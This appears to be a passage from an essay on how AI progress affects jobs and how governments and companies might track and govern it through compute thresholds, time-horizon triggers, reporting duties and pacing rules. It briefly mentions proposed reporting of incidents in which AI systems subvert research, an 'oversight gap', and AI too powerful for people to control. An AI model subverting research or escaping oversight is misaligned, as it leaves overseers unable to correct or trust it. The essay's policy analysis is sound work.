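Higher productivity needn't reduce employment. In the example of the $240 task, a model with an 80% success rate leaves $108 of human work per task: $60 for the check and an average of $48 for redoing failures. If the employer passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls from $240 to $128. Total human work then falls if customers buy the same amount, but rises if they buy more than 2.2 times as much.

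The work may also go to different people. Suppose junior staff used to do the task and senior staff now do the checking. Juniors do only a fifth as much work per task as before, while seniors have extra work. Young people could find it harder to get hired even if total employment hardly changed.

Economists at Stanford have reported that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. Other researchers find no clear effect of AI on employment, or attribute the gap to higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. Such a gap is also easy to misread as a count of lost jobs. If employment falls from 100 to 95 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 110 in other jobs, the gap is about 14%, but employment in exposed jobs has fallen by only 5%.

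To separate AI from other causes, researchers can compare employment among young and older workers in the same occupation at the same firm, since a rise in interest rates, for example, should affect the whole firm. This comparison doesn't fully isolate AI's effect, because firms that need to save money often stop hiring juniors first, with or without AI. Researchers could also check whether the gap grew most at firms that used AI heavily, and whether it began only after they adopted it.

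He et al. found little sign that AI made junior developers redundant at their company. Output rose by 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study measured the output of people who had jobs there, so it doesn't show whether the company would have hired more juniors without AI. Margondai et al. say that experiments clearly show human work shifting towards judgment and checking, but that this shift is barely visible yet in labour-market data.

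### Narrow and broad capabilities

Which jobs change first depends on which abilities improve. Brundage reviewed several theories of this. According to one from 2004, machines would take over routine tasks before non-routine ones. In another, from 2013, the main obstacles to automation were social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation. He objected that these theories, like the AI tests of the time, were static.

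The evidence since then has been mixed. Programming is not routine work, yet by April 2026 the company in He and colleagues' study labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Physical work has been harder to automate. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Stanford HAI that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it would extend to other work where results are easy to verify, such as mathematics and much of programming. AI might then solve old mathematical problems while progress remained slow in fields where results are harder to verify.

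Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms was e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1, where the terms measure how strongly past discoveries and better AI affect the flow of new improvements. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition becomes

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ + s > 1

The term *s* describes how the benefit of better algorithms to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. If efficiency rises by 1% and each further gain then helps broad capabilities 0.2% less, *s* is −0.2. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.1, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Adding *s* lowers the total to 0.9, so growth in broad capabilities slows down. This could happen if practical work needs data that better algorithms can't supply.

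Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is less clean in practice. A system built to improve algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere. Brundage pointed out that a narrow system can also be profitable and widely used. But forecasters should be careful about predicting changes in nursing or management from capability scores weighted towards mathematics and programming.

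### Does slow diffusion set the pace?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's economic effects will depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it and change how they work. They expect this to take decades, even if the underlying methods improve quickly.

Some historical evidence supports them. He and colleagues note that large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff. Their own case is also consistent with this, since a company with generous budgets and strong pressure from the top still needed ten months to reach its target in one department, and had to rebuild its review process along the way. A hospital with old software and strict rules would presumably need much longer.

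People took up generative AI faster than they took up computers, and can often use it on machines they already own, so the comparison between the two is inconclusive. But large gains in productivity probably require reorganising institutions such as hospitals, which is much harder than signing up for a chatbot. I find the case for slow diffusion persuasive for productivity and employment, at least while people still have to check much of what AI does.

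The speed of a change also affects how much harm it does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the costs of a transition may rise with its pace, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports grew suddenly and displaced workers elsewhere. Laws and regulators might also fall behind if AI spreads quickly.

Some harms, most clearly cyber attacks, require hardly any diffusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker pays $20 for each AI attempt to break into a company and gains $5,000 from each success. The attacker doesn't pay $60 to have the work checked or $240 to have a failure redone, so the attacks are profitable if more than 0.4% of them succeed, compared with 33% for the legitimate employer. A model could therefore be useful to criminals while it is still far too unreliable for ordinary business.

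An attacker also doesn't need to retrain staff or persuade a regulator, and one small group can reach thousands of targets. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, so it is the kind of work in which Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest.

Attackers also face bottlenecks. They need access to a capable model, which its developer may restrict, and they have to turn a break-in into money without getting caught. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. But defence depends on diffusion, because every organisation has to install the fix for each weakness. If a bank does this in a day and a small clinic takes six months, criminals have much longer to attack the clinic.

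## Using measurements of progress in governance

Installing security fixes, retraining staff and writing rules all take time, so a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will usually start too late. Anticipatory governance is a way to prepare without knowing what will happen. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed it with colleagues, largely through work on nanotechnology. In a 2014 article he described it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while people still can.

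Guston's approach combines foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures instead of picking the most likely one. Engagement means asking the public what they would want in those futures, before companies and officials make the main decisions. Integration means having social scientists work alongside researchers in laboratories, so that questions about social effects come up while the design can still change.

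Anticipatory governance means preparing for several plausible futures instead of relying on one prediction. A government that plans only for AI to handle month-long jobs in 2030 will be unprepared if this happens in 2028, and may have an outdated programme if it happens in 2035. Like a fire drill, preparing for several futures is worthwhile even if nobody has predicted the event. Governments still need measurements, first to decide which futures are plausible and later to see which one is happening.

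### Public monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments themselves measure the capabilities and effects of AI. Otherwise officials depend on companies that know far more than they do. Monitoring requires measurements that stay comparable over time and staff who can run the tests. Those staff can then judge a company's claims about a new model.

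The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing to a shared international monitor of AI progress. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back it. It reviews the evidence for policymakers but does not set rules. The first edition came out in January 2025, and a shorter "Key Update" followed later that year.

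In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why yearly reporting is too slow. Reasoning models were new in January, but within months every major developer was training its general-purpose models to reason. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25%, and the best 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

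If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reports, but only 2.8-fold between reports six months apart. More frequent reports help less with tracking social effects. Bengio and colleagues point out that effects on productivity take time to appear and that researchers need more time to collect data on them.

### Decisions that don't need an agreed forecast

Scenarios are useful when one choice works reasonably well in most of them. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency is preparing for AI that can break into ordinary company networks without help. These invented costs, in millions of dollars, include the damage from attacks:

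| What the agency does now | If the capability arrives in five years | If it arrives in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 100 |
| Trains a small team that can expand quickly | 10 | 30 |
| Builds a full service | 40 | 20 |

If these are the only two possibilities, waiting has the lowest expected cost when the chance of early arrival is below 12.5%, the small team when it is between 12.5% and 75%, and the full service when it is above 75%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 20% and 70% should therefore both advise the agency to choose the small team, even though they disagree strongly about the timing.

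For a decision like this, the agency needs a credible range more than a precise forecast. It also needs to decide in advance which results would lead it to expand the team, because officials who wait for the results can easily find a reason to delay.

### Rules that take two years

Suppose a rule takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement. In that time, time horizons would grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months (2^(24/7)) and 64-fold if they double every four months (2⁶). If the best time horizon is three hours at the first draft, it would be about 32 hours when enforcement begins in the first case and 192 hours in the second.

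Lawmakers can reduce this problem by enacting the duty early and having it take effect when a measurement reaches a set threshold. A threshold of ten times today's time horizon would be reached after about 23 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, the capability would arrive almost a year before a rule that took 24 months to write, but a duty already enacted would apply as soon as the threshold was reached.

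The measure has to be reliable at the level set as the trigger. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used for most of 2026, so a regulator could not have used those tasks to enforce a 30-hour trigger. The law must also specify who decides whether a model has reached the trigger, and what happens if the testers change their tasks.

### Compute thresholds and how they erode

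Most existing laws use training compute as the trigger. It is a crude guide to capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chip use.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above 10²⁵ FLOP | above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Main adjustment | the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold | developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties |
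| Who can change the number | the Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | the state legislature, with yearly advice from California's technology department from 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the EU threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

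A fixed compute threshold misses more models with a given capability as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today (the EU threshold) will need only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three years (10²⁵/3³). With twofold growth it would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴, and with tenfold growth 10²². Estimates of efficiency growth cover this whole range, so lawmakers can't write in advance a reliable schedule for lowering the threshold.

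This may already matter in California, where, by Anthropic's account, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the state's threshold, although some are among the most capable in the world. The law applies to a company that has even one model above the threshold, but the duties for each new frontier model don't cover the company's models below it.

Annual reviews may also be too slow. If the training compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes twice the threshold today will take less than the threshold within eight months. The EU's arrangement is better suited to this because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities or number of users. But the Commission can use that power only if someone measures models below the threshold.

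Whether to lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. If lawmakers worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If they want to watch the newest and least understood models, it may have to rise, because more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold as compute budgets grow.

### Anthropic's threshold

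Companies can also tie their own commitments to measurements. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal, according to Rodriguez.

Anthropic now says it has met the threshold, but the date is disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that AI's speed-up was still below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

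METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. If the July models had already crossed it, the declaration came almost four months late, which is about how long the time horizon has recently taken to double.

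The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, this implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes 2 would not act on this result, but a company that acts at, for example, a 25% chance of having passed 2 would already have started. A commitment should therefore state both the threshold and how sure the company must be that it has crossed it before it has to act.

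A threshold based on overall pace also gives a late warning, because researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of 2 before overall progress doubles. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must increase by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in how much of the speed-up is due to AI, she estimates that labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 after researchers have spent several months using up the easier ideas.

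On the same assumptions, if labour rose threefold, algorithms would improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. A company could treat a gain in labour of that size as an earlier warning, but most figures for labour come from asking staff, which is weak evidence. A threshold based on the pace of progress covers the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

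### Compulsory reporting

Voluntary commitments let each company choose what it measures and when it publishes. CSET argues that collecting indicators more systematically would give a much clearer picture of automated AI research, though it warns that an extreme intelligence explosion might still be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

OpenAI supports mandatory national rules in the United States that depend on what a model can do. The rules would include common testing, independent assessment, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside AI companies for OpenAI's technology to be governed democratically. In November, it added that these companies should have to track indicators of progress towards recursive self-improvement and report them publicly.

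*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and suggests who should collect them. Companies could start with simple ones, such as researcher headcount, how they divide compute between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Outsiders could estimate some of these from public sources. For governments, the paper recommends confidential reporting on matters such as compute, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research. This information might be published only as industry totals.

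Chan and colleagues also want to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A single metric rarely shows this gap. It may be fine for a company to let AI make more high-stakes decisions, and a small rise in faulty AI-written work may be fine too, but they would worry if both rose together. They also recommend comparing how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities work, because doubling the pace of capabilities work is more dangerous if safety research hasn't sped up too.

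Federal reporting duties were still proposals in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk framework. The law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain, however, because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

### Proposals to slow down

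Some people want to use measurements to limit the pace of AI development as well as track it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his first essay on pacing the same month. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

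*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

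If time horizons double every four months and new models arrive continuously, researchers who wait 14 days for each new model work with models whose time horizons are about 8% shorter than the newest model's. A 60-day wait makes them 29% shorter, and a 90-day wait 40%. But a longer wait gives evaluators more time to work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 14.

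Pachocki has proposed a shared limit that companies could pass only after meeting a specific safety requirement, with perplexity as one possible measure. Besides the problem with tokenizers, Hindustan Times notes that scores may be hard to compare between companies that train on different data. A limit on perplexity alone would also not stop developers from making progress through post-training.

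Others consider these approaches too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. A ban would also require measurements before training finished, because somebody would have to decide which systems are too powerful.

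### Objections to governing by measurement

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. For example, a developer can stop training just below a compute threshold or choose a flattering baseline for measuring its pace of progress. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that lawmakers could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already keeps one framework to comply with California's law and a separate policy of its own.

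Using several measures makes gaming harder, especially if inspectors keep some tests secret and change them regularly. But changing the tests interrupts the series of comparable results that monitoring depends on. A regulator could link the old and new results by running both sets of tests side by side for a while, though this would cost more.

Forecasts can also intensify a race. A government that expects a rival to automate AI research next year may cut its own safety checks to get there first. Keeping forecasts secret doesn't reliably prevent this, because people also race in response to rumours. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had very few. Good measurements can ease such fears, but they can also confirm that a rival is close. Forecasters can at least publish the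 range of plausible dates and the chance of a slower outcome, to help readers avoid mistaking the earliest plausible date for the expected one.

Companies control most of the data, which makes their promises hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the delayed training run or will see the new one. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Penalties for false reports to a regulator could likewise make other claims more credible.

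The other answer is to embed evaluators in the companies, a modern form of what Guston called integration. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of the arrangement. He also thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Access also does little for the public if the company can suppress the evaluators' findings.

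The dispute over METR's assessment centers on redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in his post in ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

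OpenAI weighed the same trade-off differently when it published its perplexity series. Pachocki wrote that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!", as thezvi records.

The two companies disclosed different kinds of information, however. A perplexity series shows how fast a company's models are improving but not how it improves them. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate of the pace but withheld much of the evidence about causes. McCandlish's argument is strong for technical details that a competitor could copy, but weaker for figures such as the share of research spending that goes to AI agents. Those figures would help outsiders judge the strength of the feedback loop without revealing how to build a better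 model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

Companies could avoid part of the problem by reporting confidentially to a government that published only totals. With few companies, though, totals can reveal a lot. If a regulator publishes an average for two companies, each can work out the other's figure exactly. With three, a company that spends 40% of its research budget on AI agents and sees an average of 30% knows that its two rivals average 25%. Broad ranges would reveal less, but would still show whether the share was closer to 5% or 50%.
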